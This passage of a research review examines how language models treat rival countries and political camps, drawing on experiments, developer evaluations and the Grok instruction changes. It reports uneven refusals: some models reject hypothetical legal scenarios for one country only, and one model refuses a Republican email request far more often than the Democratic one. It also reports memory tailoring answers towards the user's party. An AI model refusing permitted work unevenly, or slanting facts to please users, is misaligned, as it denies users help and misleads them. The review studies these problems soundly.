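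Claude marked down Chinese and Russian support much more for the cyber platform than for the customs platform, a difference that is not visible in its averages. For the customs platform, it scored Chinese support 8 points below American support and Russian support only 1 point below. For the cyber platform, the gaps were about 27 and 29 points. This looks like a judgement about risk, since a government that hacks its neighbours would gain more from reading their security alerts than from faster export forms. Gemini's scores are harder to defend on those grounds, because it took about 49 points off for Russian support for both policies.

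In their justifications, the models treated Western support as a sign of competence and Chinese or Russian support as a warning. DeepSeek wrote that "EU support adds credibility" but that Russian backing "may signal ulterior motives". Claude associated Chinese support for the cyber platform with "potential data access" and surveillance. The models usually mentioned the policy's merits, such as less paperwork and faster warnings, favourably whoever supported it.

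Asking for a justification also changed the scores. DeepSeek's fell by 23 points for China and 33 for Russia, while Gemini's rose by 19 and 16. DeepSeek seemed to treat all four supporters alike when asked only for numbers, but seemed more suspicious of Russia than GPT-5 or Claude did when asked to explain its scores. Neither result is better evidence of the model's real attitude, and Chupilkin recommends testing models both ways.

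The design leaves several explanations open. Every version of the policy had a named supporter, so a gap of 14 points could mean that China's name lowers a score, that America's name raises it, or both. The instructions also described the task as a survey simulation, not a request for the model's own opinion. A model could therefore reasonably have predicted how survey respondents would answer, perhaps Western ones in particular. The experiment included no supporter such as India or Brazil, so it cannot show whether the models give lower scores to policies backed by rivals of the West or by non-Western governments in general.

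### "A person from China"

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, attributed statements to private individuals instead of governments. *Science Advances* published the journal version, *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, in November 2025. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral Large) each wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, from face masks to the war in Gaza. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no author, and the others attributed the statement to "a person", a person from the United States, France or China, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models.

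When the models did not know who had written a statement, average agreement stayed above 90 per cent for every pairing of the model that wrote it and the model that rated it. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek's agreement fell most, by 6.2 per cent across all topics. On the three topics in international politics (Taiwan's sovereignty and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza), DeepSeek's agreement fell by 24.4 per cent and Grok 2's by 14.2 per cent. The falls for Mistral and o3-mini were below 5 per cent, and Mistral's was not statistically significant.

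Some ratings fell sharply. Grok 2 had written a statement in favour of recognising Taiwan as an independent state. DeepSeek rated it 85 per cent when the author was given as "a person" and 0 per cent when given as "a person from China". With the same change of author, the rating for a defence of press freedom fell from 95 to 20 per cent, and the rating for a pro-Ukrainian statement that DeepSeek itself had written fell from 95 to 15. Germani and Spitale chose these cases as illustrations, so they do not show how far ratings usually fall.

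The models did not mark down everything attributed to Chinese people, as they would have if they simply distrusted them. The Chinese attribution had no visible effect on environmental topics. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek and Mistral agreed slightly more with supposedly Chinese authors than with anonymous ones, and slightly less with supposedly American ones. An American attribution could also sharply reduce agreement. Grok 2 gave a statement in favour of universal, publicly funded health care an agreement score of 95 per cent when it was attributed to "a person" and 0 per cent when it was attributed to "a person from the USA", on the grounds that it did not fit the American system.

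Ratings seem to fall most when a statement clashes with what the model expects someone from that country to say. DeepSeek explained its 0 per cent agreement by saying that it expected a Chinese person to support the One-China principle, Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China. Germani and Spitale argue that models assume people share their government's views and then judge the statement by those views. If they are right, DeepSeek was applying Beijing's standards to a Chinese author. Its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence similarly fell from 50 per cent to 0 when the researchers told it that it had written the statement itself. Loi also thinks that the clearest examples show a mismatch between source and position, which is narrower than the "anti-Chinese bias" that Germani and Spitale report.

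If this explanation is right, the models don't have one fault but may have another. A model with this habit would mark down admissions against interest, such as an officer in B's army saying that B's missile hit the clinic, even though they deserve extra weight. As with the forged post by B's general, doubt about who wrote a statement is no reason to call its argument weaker. If DeepSeek suspected a false attribution, it should have given the same rating as for an unnamed author.

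To separate distrust from surprise, researchers could attribute the same two statements, one for Taiwan's independence and one against, to both a Chinese and an American author. Distrust of Chinese people would lower the Chinese author's ratings on both statements, while surprise would lower only the rating for the pro-independence one. Germani and Spitale did not compare opposing statements this way. Loi has since done so, but with political organisations instead of nationalities.

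### Rival accounts of the same event

A model can favour one country's version of events even when it isn't told whose version it is. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) covers 109 historical events, such as the First Opium War, that involved two of four countries: the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union. For each event, a model read a neutral description and two unlabelled viewpoints, one from each country. It then chose the viewpoint it considered correct, or answered that both were wrong or both equally correct.

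On the events involving the United States and China, GPT-4o-mini chose the American viewpoint 81 per cent of the time and the Chinese one 19 per cent. The Russian model GigaChat-Max chose the American viewpoint 71 per cent of the time and the Chinese one 14 per cent. The Chinese model Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick most often answered that both viewpoints were equally correct, and chose the American one only slightly more often than the Chinese one.

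Salnikov and colleagues conclude that the models are biased towards the United States. That conclusion follows only if the two countries' viewpoints are equally accurate on average, and the researchers did not score them for accuracy. A model that always chose the better-supported account would also favour one country if that country's accounts were better supported. Llama's frequent answer that both sides were equally correct could equally be false balance. Other language models drafted some of the viewpoints before the researchers revised them, so one side's case may have been argued better.

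To reduce the bias, the researchers added a sentence asking for an unbiased answer, free of stereotypes. This changed very little. GPT-4o-mini's preference for the American viewpoint went from 81 to 83 per cent, and GigaChat's from 71 to 67. When told to answer as a Chinese patriot, however, all four models chose the Chinese viewpoint at least 92 per cent of the time, so they could adopt a side's standards on request. The request for fairness may have had less effect because it gave the models no rule for weighing the two accounts, while "patriot" specified which one to choose.

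Labelling each account with its country had mixed effects. With labels, GigaChat chose the American account only 14 per cent of the time and usually called the two equally correct. GPT-4o-mini's preference for the American account rose from 76 to 91 per cent on events involving Britain and the United States. The researchers also swapped the labels on the American and Chinese accounts. Llama then rejected both accounts in 76 per cent of its answers about the two countries, and Qwen did so in 67 per cent. Salnikov and colleagues suggest that the models were confused. The models may also have detected that the labels were wrong, which would make this another case of surprise.

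### The same crime with the countries swapped

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with publicly available weights on 61 scenarios about war crimes, aggression and other violations of international law. The scenarios were set in the future so that they could not match real events, and each had two versions, with the attacker and victim swapped. Each model classified the act in law, rated its severity, and argued the case for each country. The prompt supplied the facts, so neither country's honesty was at issue, and a record of lying could not justify a difference between a model's answers to the two versions.

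Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, compared the paired answers for loaded language, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and assignment of responsibility. It gave each pair of answers a total score from 0 (equal treatment) to 15. All seven models treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than fictional countries or peaceful pairs such as France and Germany, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. They treated China and Taiwan least evenly, with an average score of 5.3, followed by Russia and Ukraine with 5.2. A second judge from a different developer ranked the models in nearly the same order, and hiding the countries' names from the judges made little difference.

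The fictional countries are an important control because models are inconsistent even when politics is not involved. Rewording a prompt's opening sentence without changing the countries also produced substantial differences between answers. An audit that swapped Russia and Ukraine and counted every difference as bias would therefore have overstated the bias.

Some of the unevenness came from models rejecting the scenario. The smaller of two Qwen3.5 models rejected the premise for only one country in 22 per cent of the pairs in conflict or tension. Leaving out the pairs with rejected premises lowered its score from 4.96 to 3.27. A model might have a defensible reason to reject only one version, since an attack by Taiwan on China is less plausible than the reverse. But the user asked for a legal analysis of a hypothetical case, and a model that analyses one version and dismisses the other makes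 one country's possible crimes harder to discuss. Explicitly telling the models to accept the premise reduced the unevenness in both Qwen models and in MiniMax-M2.7.

### Where the preference arises

Training text explains only part of these preferences. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven *base models*, which had learned only to predict text, with the chat versions their developers made from them by post-training. The models came from American, French and Chinese companies. Bladon and Bent gave them 79 short scenarios covering 28 pairs of countries, in English, French and Chinese. In one, the second country shoots down an aircraft from the first that has entered its airspace. The first country blames a navigation error, and the second calls the intrusion deliberate.

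The model had to choose which country had acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which had acted less justifiably. If it really preferred one country, it should choose a different country in each question. Bladon and Bent based their main results on the 31 scenarios in which it usually did. They also reversed the order of the countries and averaged the results, so that a habit of picking the first option would cancel out.

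The researchers measured the probability the model gave to each answer, rather than counting its choices, and converted it to *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds. On this scale, 0 is neutral and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in a country's favour. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 base model scored −0.15 on China, which was not significantly different from neutral. The chat version scored +2.91, or about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

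The other developers' models changed less. Post-training moved all three Western models away from China, by between 0.72 and 2.04. It moved three of the four Chinese models towards China, though only Qwen ended clearly in China's favour, and moved the fourth, Yi, slightly away. Six of the seven models therefore shifted in the direction you would expect from where their developer is based. A split at least that lopsided, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in eight, but a test that also considered the size of the shifts gave stronger evidence.

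Bladon and Bent tested invented countries whose names sounded Chinese, English, Arabic or Slavic, or had no obvious origin. Qwen favoured "Zhaodong" most and "Bretherland" least, while Mistral favoured Bretherland most and put Zhaodong well below neutral. Invented countries have no record of honesty or aggression to justify treating them differently, so this result is better evidence of unfairness than any gap between real countries, at least for the two models tested.

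Instructions helped only partly here too. When Bladon and Bent told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible regardless of the countries involved, its preference for China on the "more justifiable" question fell from about 22:1 to about 4:1. When Qwen wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, its final choices were almost evenly split between China and its opponents, although the underlying probabilities still leaned towards China. Like Chupilkin's results, this suggests that the size of a bias depends a good deal on how researchers ask the question.

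The paper's title claims more than the experiment can establish. A base model continues text and has not learned to answer multiple-choice questions, so it might have a preference that the test doesn't reveal. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that post-training may sometimes reveal a bias instead of creating one. This is less likely for Qwen, whose base model concentrated its probability on the two permitted answers. Mistral's base model gave them almost no probability, so its apparent neutrality is weak evidence that it was unbiased. The companies also do not disclose enough about post-training to show whether human raters, example answers, safety training or something else caused the shifts. All the models were small, so larger commercial ones may behave differently.

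The finding fits the earlier evidence about training text. Waight and colleagues changed a model's answers about China by training it on state-scripted articles, and Ceron and colleagues found that most models' stances on domestic policy were already present before post-training. Text may teach a model what people say about each country, while post-training affects which of those associations appear in its answers. To test this, researchers would need to question the same model at many stages of training, using questions that work equally well at each. Developers can already do this, but outsiders usually see only the finished model.

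### The language of the question

Mistral's chat model disfavoured France by odds of about 4 to 1 when Bladon and Bent asked in English, but mildly favoured it when they asked in French. Chinese prompts moved five of the seven chat models further towards China. But the base models also moved that way, and the extra movement in the chat models was not statistically significant, so the effect of language may come more from training text than from post-training.

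*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras et al., 2026) measures how much what a model writes as neutral depends on the language of the prompt. The researchers tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, including immigration, gender and AI regulation. For each topic and language, each model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. The researchers trained a simple classifier to separate the passages for and against, then used it to place the neutral passages on a scale between the two. The average position of the neutral passages is the model's *neutral point*. If a model's neutral passages on immigration fall closer to the "for" side in Thai than in English, its neutral point has moved.

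Language accounted for 62 per cent of the systematic variation in neutral points, the topic for 26 per cent, and the choice of model for 12 per cent. The models tended to shift in the same way, so the average of ten of them predicted the eleventh's pattern fairly well. Switching to another company's assistant may therefore change an answer less than asking in another language. Applying one correction per language would not solve the problem, because the same language could lean one way on democracy and the other way on crime or health care.

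These percentages need careful reading, because systematic variation was only 12 per cent of the total. The rest came from differences between passages on the same topic in the same language, and mostly reflected how the researchers worded the request. Replacing one word with a near-synonym, such as "about" with "regarding", moved the neutral point more than half as far as changing the language did, so some of the language effect could come from the particular translations. The topics were social and political issues rather than disputes between countries, and a model's neutral point does not show whether its passages are accurate.

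The broadest evidence on an actual war comes from Chupilkin (2026). *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* asked three newer models, in 112 languages, to rate their agreement with 20 statements about the war in Ukraine. Half the statements took Russia's side, for example by defending its use of force to keep Ukraine out of NATO, and half took Ukraine's. The score was average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, and could range from −100 to 100. The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by very different amounts: −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian, −43 in Mandarin and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic.

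Countries whose languages produced more pro-Ukrainian answers also tended to give Ukraine more aid relative to the size of their economies (correlation 0.71). Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda may have entered the training text in many languages, but did not trace any particular narrative. Some of the scores may also reflect a shortage of training text. If models answer less decisively in languages for which they have little of it, their scores will move towards zero and look more favourable to Russia. That could explain the score for Sango, but hardly those for Russian or Mandarin.

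Differences in scores between languages show a fault that differences between sources can't show by themselves. Russia's and Ukraine's records are the same whether a user asks in Swedish or Mandarin. If a statement means the same thing in both languages but gets different scores, at least one score is the wrong response to the evidence, even if nobody knows what the right score is.

### From approval to belief

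Most of these experiments measure approval or agreement rather than belief in a factual claim. Someone might oppose a cyber platform because Russia supports it and still believe the Russian army's report that a bridge has collapsed. Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025), in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, found that favour and belief can be linked. They told GPT-4o and DeepSeek how favourably to regard a world leader, on a scale from 1 to 5, and then asked how far the models agreed with false statements about that leader. The more favourable the instruction, the more the models agreed with flattering falsehoods, such as a story that Vladimir Putin had knelt before Xi Jinping. Their agreement with hostile falsehoods depended less on the instruction, especially in GPT-4o. Because the favour came from the prompt, the models may have been playing a part, and the experiment does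 not show that a preference acquired in training has the same effect.

Models' wording may also show how they treat wartime claims. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) counted phrases in what four models wrote about the war in Ukraine. Russia "claims" something 224 times, while Ukraine "denies" something 20 times and Russia once. "Claims" usually signals doubt, yet the same texts describe Russian assertions as confirmed about twice as often as Ukrainian ones. The models also mentioned Russia more than one and a half times as often as Ukraine, so the raw counts exaggerate the contrast. Someone would have to check which claims were true to find out whether the models doubted Russia too much.

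The same problem affects every source gap between real governments. In the clinic example, A's record justified believing its accusations 22 points more than B's. A source gap of 22 points would therefore be right, while an assistant with a gap of 5 points would be giving B too much credit, A too little, or both. An audit that rewarded small gaps would score the assistant with the 5-point gap higher. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) compares models with a reference ranking that it treats as unbiased, rather than with equal treatment of countries. Its four models almost always ranked the United States higher than the reference did, and mostly ranked China lower. But such a comparison can reveal unfair scepticism only if the reference reflects how often each government's claims prove true.

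None of these experiments attributes the same factual claim about a strike to Kyiv and then to Moscow, and compares how much the model believes each version with how accurate the two ministries have been on such claims. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether GPT-5's 17-point gap between American and Russian support is too large, too small or about right.

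## Do models hold rival political camps to the same standard?

Developers publish scores for how their models treat rival parties, but rarely for how they treat governments at war. They have a commercial reason to publish the party scores. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, has publicly accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology, and Tech Policy Press describes AI companies as on the defensive against complaints that their models are biased against conservatives.

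Like warring governments, political parties make claims about the world, have track records, and gain when people believe them. But much of what divides parties is values. A test of fairness between parties can measure how readily a model accepts each camp's claims or how well it serves each camp's supporters, and the developers' tests mostly measure the latter.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

In November 2025, Anthropic released an automated test called Paired Prompts. Each pair consists of two requests on the same contentious topic from opposing political positions, such as one about Democratic health care policy and its Republican counterpart. The set has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and the tasks range from persuasive essays to funny stories. A grader model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads the answers and applies three criteria:

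- *Even-handedness*: both requests get helpful answers, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
- *Opposing perspectives*: the answer acknowledges the other side through caveats or counterarguments.
- *Refusals*: the model declines to help.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 66. Opus acknowledged opposing views most often, but in only 46 per cent of its answers. That isn't necessarily a fault, since someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want a rebuttal in it. Llama refused most often, at 9 per cent, and Grok almost never did.

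Claude's scores have since risen. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), published in April, gives 95 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published in October, gives higher scores. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 all scored 99 per cent, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on an automated news site. The article adds that five Anthropic pages did not give the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that run. The rise could therefore come from better models, a different grader or different prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, describes the model as only slightly more even-handed on political prompts than its predecessor,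 Opus 5.

The Stochastic Parrot also ran 36 pairs of its own, and judges from two other developers found Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. With so few pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from 82 to 100 per cent. In the most striking result, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused the Republican version of one email request in seven of ten attempts and the Democratic version in one of ten. That is a single request, but a user who ran into it would have good reason to complain.

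Anthropic wrote this test, trains Claude towards the trait the test measures, and used Claude as the grader. Some evidence suggests that the grader did not simply favour Anthropic's models. Two rival models scored higher than Claude, and Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92 per cent of even-handedness judgements, compared with 85 per cent agreement between human graders in a similar exercise. Anthropic has also published the prompts and grading instructions, so anyone can repeat the test. However, two models can agree because they make the same mistakes. The Claude models also ran with standing instructions that describe the behaviour the test rewards, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any.

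The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. In an appendix, Anthropic explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which the tested model pleasantly avoided one of the two requests, saying only that the issue was complex. GPT-5 also passed some pairs in which one side got a noticeably more persuasive case. Claude failed both kinds of pair. Llama's score therefore depends partly on whether the grader considers an evasive answer fair.

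A model can score highly and still misjudge how credible each camp's claims are. Suppose one user asks for an essay arguing that tariffs have raised prices, and another asks for an essay arguing that they have not. A model that writes both equally well gets full marks, whatever it would answer if asked directly. It could still dismiss figures from one party's economists when reaching its own conclusion. The test could also penalise an accurate model, because some prompts ask what research supports a position, and an honest answer will contain less evidence when little research supports the position.

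### What OpenAI counts as bias

A month before Anthropic released its test, OpenAI published *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. It divides bias into five behaviours: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully without being asked to, and declining to discuss politics without good reason. OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from an angry liberal wording through a neutral one to an angry conservative one. A grader model scores each answer from 0 to 1 on the five behaviours.

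OpenAI reported that its models were nearly objective on neutral questions and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. Angry liberal wording biased the answers more than angry conservative wording did. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30 per cent lower than those of earlier models.

The two companies' tests detect different faults. A model that flattered liberals and conservatives equally could do well on Anthropic's even-handedness measure, because it would treat both requests the same way. It would score worse on OpenAI's test, which penalises amplifying a user's slant. But OpenAI excluded answers that draw on web searches, reasoning that separate systems find and select the sources. That is a serious omission when judging whom a model trusts, because an assistant could rely on only one party's newspapers and still summarise them in neutral language.

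OpenAI also applied its measure to a sample of real use and estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. Most of the sampled answers had nothing to do with politics. Anthropic analysed 250,000 recent Claude conversations and found that about 5.75 per cent of the American ones touched on politics, policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's share is similar, OpenAI's estimate implies that fewer than about one in 575 political answers showed bias. That rate is still low, but it covers only the five behaviours on OpenAI's list.

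OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* supports both markers that identify AI-generated content and a bill against deceptive AI material about federal candidates. These measures could help voters recognise a forged speech, but they do not affect how ChatGPT weighs two parties' claims.

### The same argument from rival groups

An outsider can measure part of what these tests miss by changing who an argument is attributed to. Between December 2025 and January 2026, Loi ran 26 evaluations with Petri, Anthropic's auditing software, in which one model questions another and a judge model scores the conversation. The questioner showed the model a short policy argument and asked it to rate the argument's strength from 0 to 1. It then showed the same text attributed to politicians, think tanks and campaign groups. Fifteen evaluations tested Claude Sonnet 4 and 11 tested GPT-4o. Of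 the 26, 21 used German sources and five used Swiss ones.

Claude's rating of an argument sometimes changed a great deal with the name attached to it. It rated an argument about the threat of hostile AI 0.65 without a name, 0.78 under Germany's federal cybersecurity agency and 0.35 under the Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers. In other conversations, it marked down a left-wing politician's argument for departing from the expected position but marked up a right-wing politician's for the same reason. An argument for keeping Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing fell from 0.65 to 0.60 under Saskia Esken, co-leader of the centre-left SPD, because it seemed at odds with her party's support for public investment. An argument for loosening the limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 under Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative, because his apparent change of mind suggested that the case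 must be strong.

Two conversations cannot establish a pattern, and the model's earlier ratings were in its context each time it gave a new one. In eight of the evaluations the name made no difference, and GPT-4o's ratings never varied by more than 0.12 within a conversation. Loi therefore treats the audit as the source of a hypothesis that a model's expectations about a speaker affect its rating of the argument's strength.

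Loi publicly registered the study's design before testing the hypothesis in *The Argument and the Letterhead* (2026). The paper uses six texts, two opposing ones on each of three subjects: American AI policy, the German borrowing limit and Swiss nuclear energy. Five chat models and one specialised evaluator gave 2,976 usable ratings, each in a separate request so that earlier ratings could not affect later ones. The main result comes from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which rated two arguments about AI policy under the names of CODEPINK, a left-wing anti-war group, and College Republicans, a conservative student organisation.

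| Argument | CODEPINK | College Republicans | College Republicans' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Civil rights | 0.74 | 0.72 | −0.02 |

CODEPINK's rating was 0.38 higher for the civil-rights argument than for the security argument, while College Republicans' was only 0.08 higher. If Sol had only a fixed preference for College Republicans and a fixed preference for the civil-rights argument, both groups' ratings would have risen by the same amount. Statisticians call this difference an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of the group's name depends on what the text argues.

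But a fixed preference could still be part of the explanation. Suppose Sol gave College Republicans a standing advantage of 0.13 and deducted 0.15 from either group when it argued out of character. That would produce all four ratings. Sol would give almost exactly the same ratings if it had no standing preference and deducted 0.28 only when CODEPINK argued out of character. Both are unfair, but a developer would need to correct them differently, because the first includes a general bias towards one group and the second is a double standard for out-of-character arguments.

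Loi also tested no version without a name, so the experiment cannot show whether CODEPINK's name lowered the security rating or College Republicans' name raised it. Sol may have doubted that CODEPINK wrote the text, or assumed that an anti-war group knows little about national security. One comparison also counts against the explanation that models simply penalise groups for breaking with their own side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed an interaction between the AfD, a far-right party, and the Junge Liberale, a liberal youth organisation, although Loi had placed both on the same side of the borrowing debate.

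GPT-4o, the oldest of the models, showed interactions below 0.05 in every comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Sol, all newer than GPT-4o, each showed interactions above 0.05 on at least one German and one Swiss comparison. GPT-4o could still be biased, because a model that marked down every argument from one party by the same amount would show no interaction.

### The same question from a Democrat and a Republican

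Loi's requests included no conversation history, but people ask about politics in accounts that may hold months of it. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a Princeton group's test of such accounts in the last days before the American midterm elections. The group recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension put the same questions to ChatGPT in each person's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two judge models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the answers from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans), without being told which answers had drawn on memory.

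ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so the group first measured how much they varied with memory off. Switching memory on added about 0.1 points to that variation on the seven-point scale. On average, the answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. ChatGPT's sources and tone barely changed, so the shift seems to come from what the answers emphasised. The judges found that only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice openly recommended a candidate.

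These effects are small, and the group calls them preliminary, but some individual answers moved much further than the average. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. For an Ohio Republican concerned about prescription drug prices, memory moved the rating from −1.5 to 0, which brought the answer closer to the user's party and, in the judges' view, also made it more balanced.

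An assistant that tailors its answers to the user's politics comes closer to adopting the standards of one side, the user's. Some tailoring is reasonable, since a farmer and a nurse may want to know different things about the same candidate. Tailoring is harder to defend when the user asks what happened at a rally or how tariffs have affected the country, because the facts are the same for everyone. Memory changed the slant of answers most when the questions were about news.

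Tests of voting advice may also not cover most of what people ask. In Anthropic's analysis, requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01 per cent of American conversations with Claude. Users more often asked where candidates stood on an issue. When answering such questions, an assistant can favour one candidate by its choice of facts without recommending anyone.

### Six models on Swedish politics

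Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, looked for political leanings in the kinds of text people ask assistants to write, such as speeches, opinion pieces and policy briefs. Shortly before Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026, they combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks and worded each request neutrally, in favour of the proposal and against it. They sent six models 148,302 requests in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the resulting texts, which the researchers scored from +2 (wholly supportive) to −2 (wholly opposed). A planned check of these classifications by human readers is not yet complete.

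With neutral wording, the ChatGPT model wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals, while Grok wrote mostly one-sided texts in favour of 50. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any proposal. This lack of opposition probably reflects a tendency to go along with the request more than political conviction. On average, texts from the five models other than Grok favoured both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83) and repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), although the two proposals are politically opposed.

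Comparisons between models are more informative, because the tendency to agree affects all of them. Grok's answers were against the third legal gender (−0.46) and almost entirely in favour of the repeal (+1.92). They also favoured requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants (+1.22), while the other models averaged very close to zero on that question. Grok's answers on migration, crime and gender were consistently further to the right than those of the other models.

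The researchers also compared the texts with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), presents this as a sign of moderation. The measure almost guarantees such a result for a cautious model, because each party's position on a proposal was −2, −1, +1 or +2 and never 0. A model that wrote only balanced texts would therefore be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and closest to the party with the mildest positions. The actual distances were between 1.45 and 1.92.

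Taking a middle position is also weak evidence that a model holds rival camps to the same standard. If one party says crime has doubled and another says it has halved, a model that reports no change is in the middle but may be wrong.

### Distrust written into Grok's instructions

Moa Johansson, one of the Swedish study's researchers, connects Grok's texts with Elon Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own political views. Musk's AI company, xAI, pursued something like this in 2025 by changing Grok's written instructions. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that in the spring xAI told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. In early July xAI told it to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", and not to avoid politically incorrect views as long as they were well supported.

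The spring wording is compatible with symmetric scepticism because it lets Grok decide how far to believe each outlet. The July wording applies the same distrust to a newspaper that corrects its errors and one that never does, so no outlet can earn an exemption by being reliable, though someone could read the wording as a harmless reminder that opinion columns contain opinions. It also covers only the media. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes an answer in which Grok told a user that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. A rule that lowers trust in newspapers but not in think tanks can favour one camp even if it names no party.

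According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, the newspaper's reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under the instructions xAI had used at different times. By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. A version for businesses that ran without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

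xAI kept changing course. In early July, after Grok had praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", the company apologised and withdrew the line about political incorrectness. On 11 July it told Grok to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". Four days later it brought back an earlier version that allowed politically incorrect answers. Users could see the results within days. On 8 July Grok said that there were potentially infinite genders, and by 11 July it called that idea "subjective fluff". No research on gender had appeared in those three days that could justify the change.

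xAI can rewrite Grok's instructions twice in a week, so old instructions are a poor guide to what Grok follows more than a year later. The Swedish results suggest that Grok's slant may now come partly from its training. Bruinsma and colleagues sent Grok 4.3 one prompt at a time through a service for programmers, which probably bypassed the instructions used on X, and it still stood apart from the other five models. In the 2025 test, Grok without those instructions had been close to its competitors. The two tests used different questions, languages and versions of Grok, so the contrast is only a reason to investigate training. If training is part of the cause, changing a sentence in the instructions will no longer be enough to undo the slant.

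### When the facts favour one camp

One of the Times's questions was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. Under the May 2025 instructions, Grok declined to choose "without neutral statistics". In June, it told an X user that right-wing violence "tends to be more deadly", which several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. Under the July instructions, Grok answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. The last two answers do not strictly contradict each other, since deaths and incidents are different measures, but the change followed new instructions from xAI rather than new evidence.

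The June answer helped one party's case, and research supported it. Such answers are difficult for every test of political bias, because accuracy will look partisan whenever the facts favour one camp, and a partisan slant can be passed off as accuracy. The American executive order on AI procurement requires both truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and a supplier may struggle to convince an agency that its model meets both requirements if the model's accurate answers favour one party.

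In the 2024 paper *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Suyash Fulay and colleagues trained several reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using collections of facts that contained very little politics. Reward models score answers during post-training so that developers can encourage the better ones. When given a left-leaning and a right-leaning political statement on the same topic, the trained reward models tended to score the left-leaning one higher. Existing reward models trained on human preferences leaned the same way, and larger models leaned further.

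Several explanations fit that result. The left-leaning statements may have been more accurate on average. The people who compiled the collections may have chosen facts or trusted authorities that suited one side. Or the left-leaning statements may have sounded more like the textbook prose that the reward models had learned to associate with truth. A language model wrote the political statements, so a difference in style between the two sides is quite possible.

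The lean was strong on climate and energy, where one camp more often disputes established findings, so accuracy could account for some of it. It was also strong on labour unions, but accuracy is a much weaker explanation there, because much of the disagreement is about how to balance workers' interests against employers', and scientific facts alone can't show that unions deserve support. A developer who attributed the whole lean to accuracy would be excusing some bias, but training all of it away would probably make the model less accurate about the climate.

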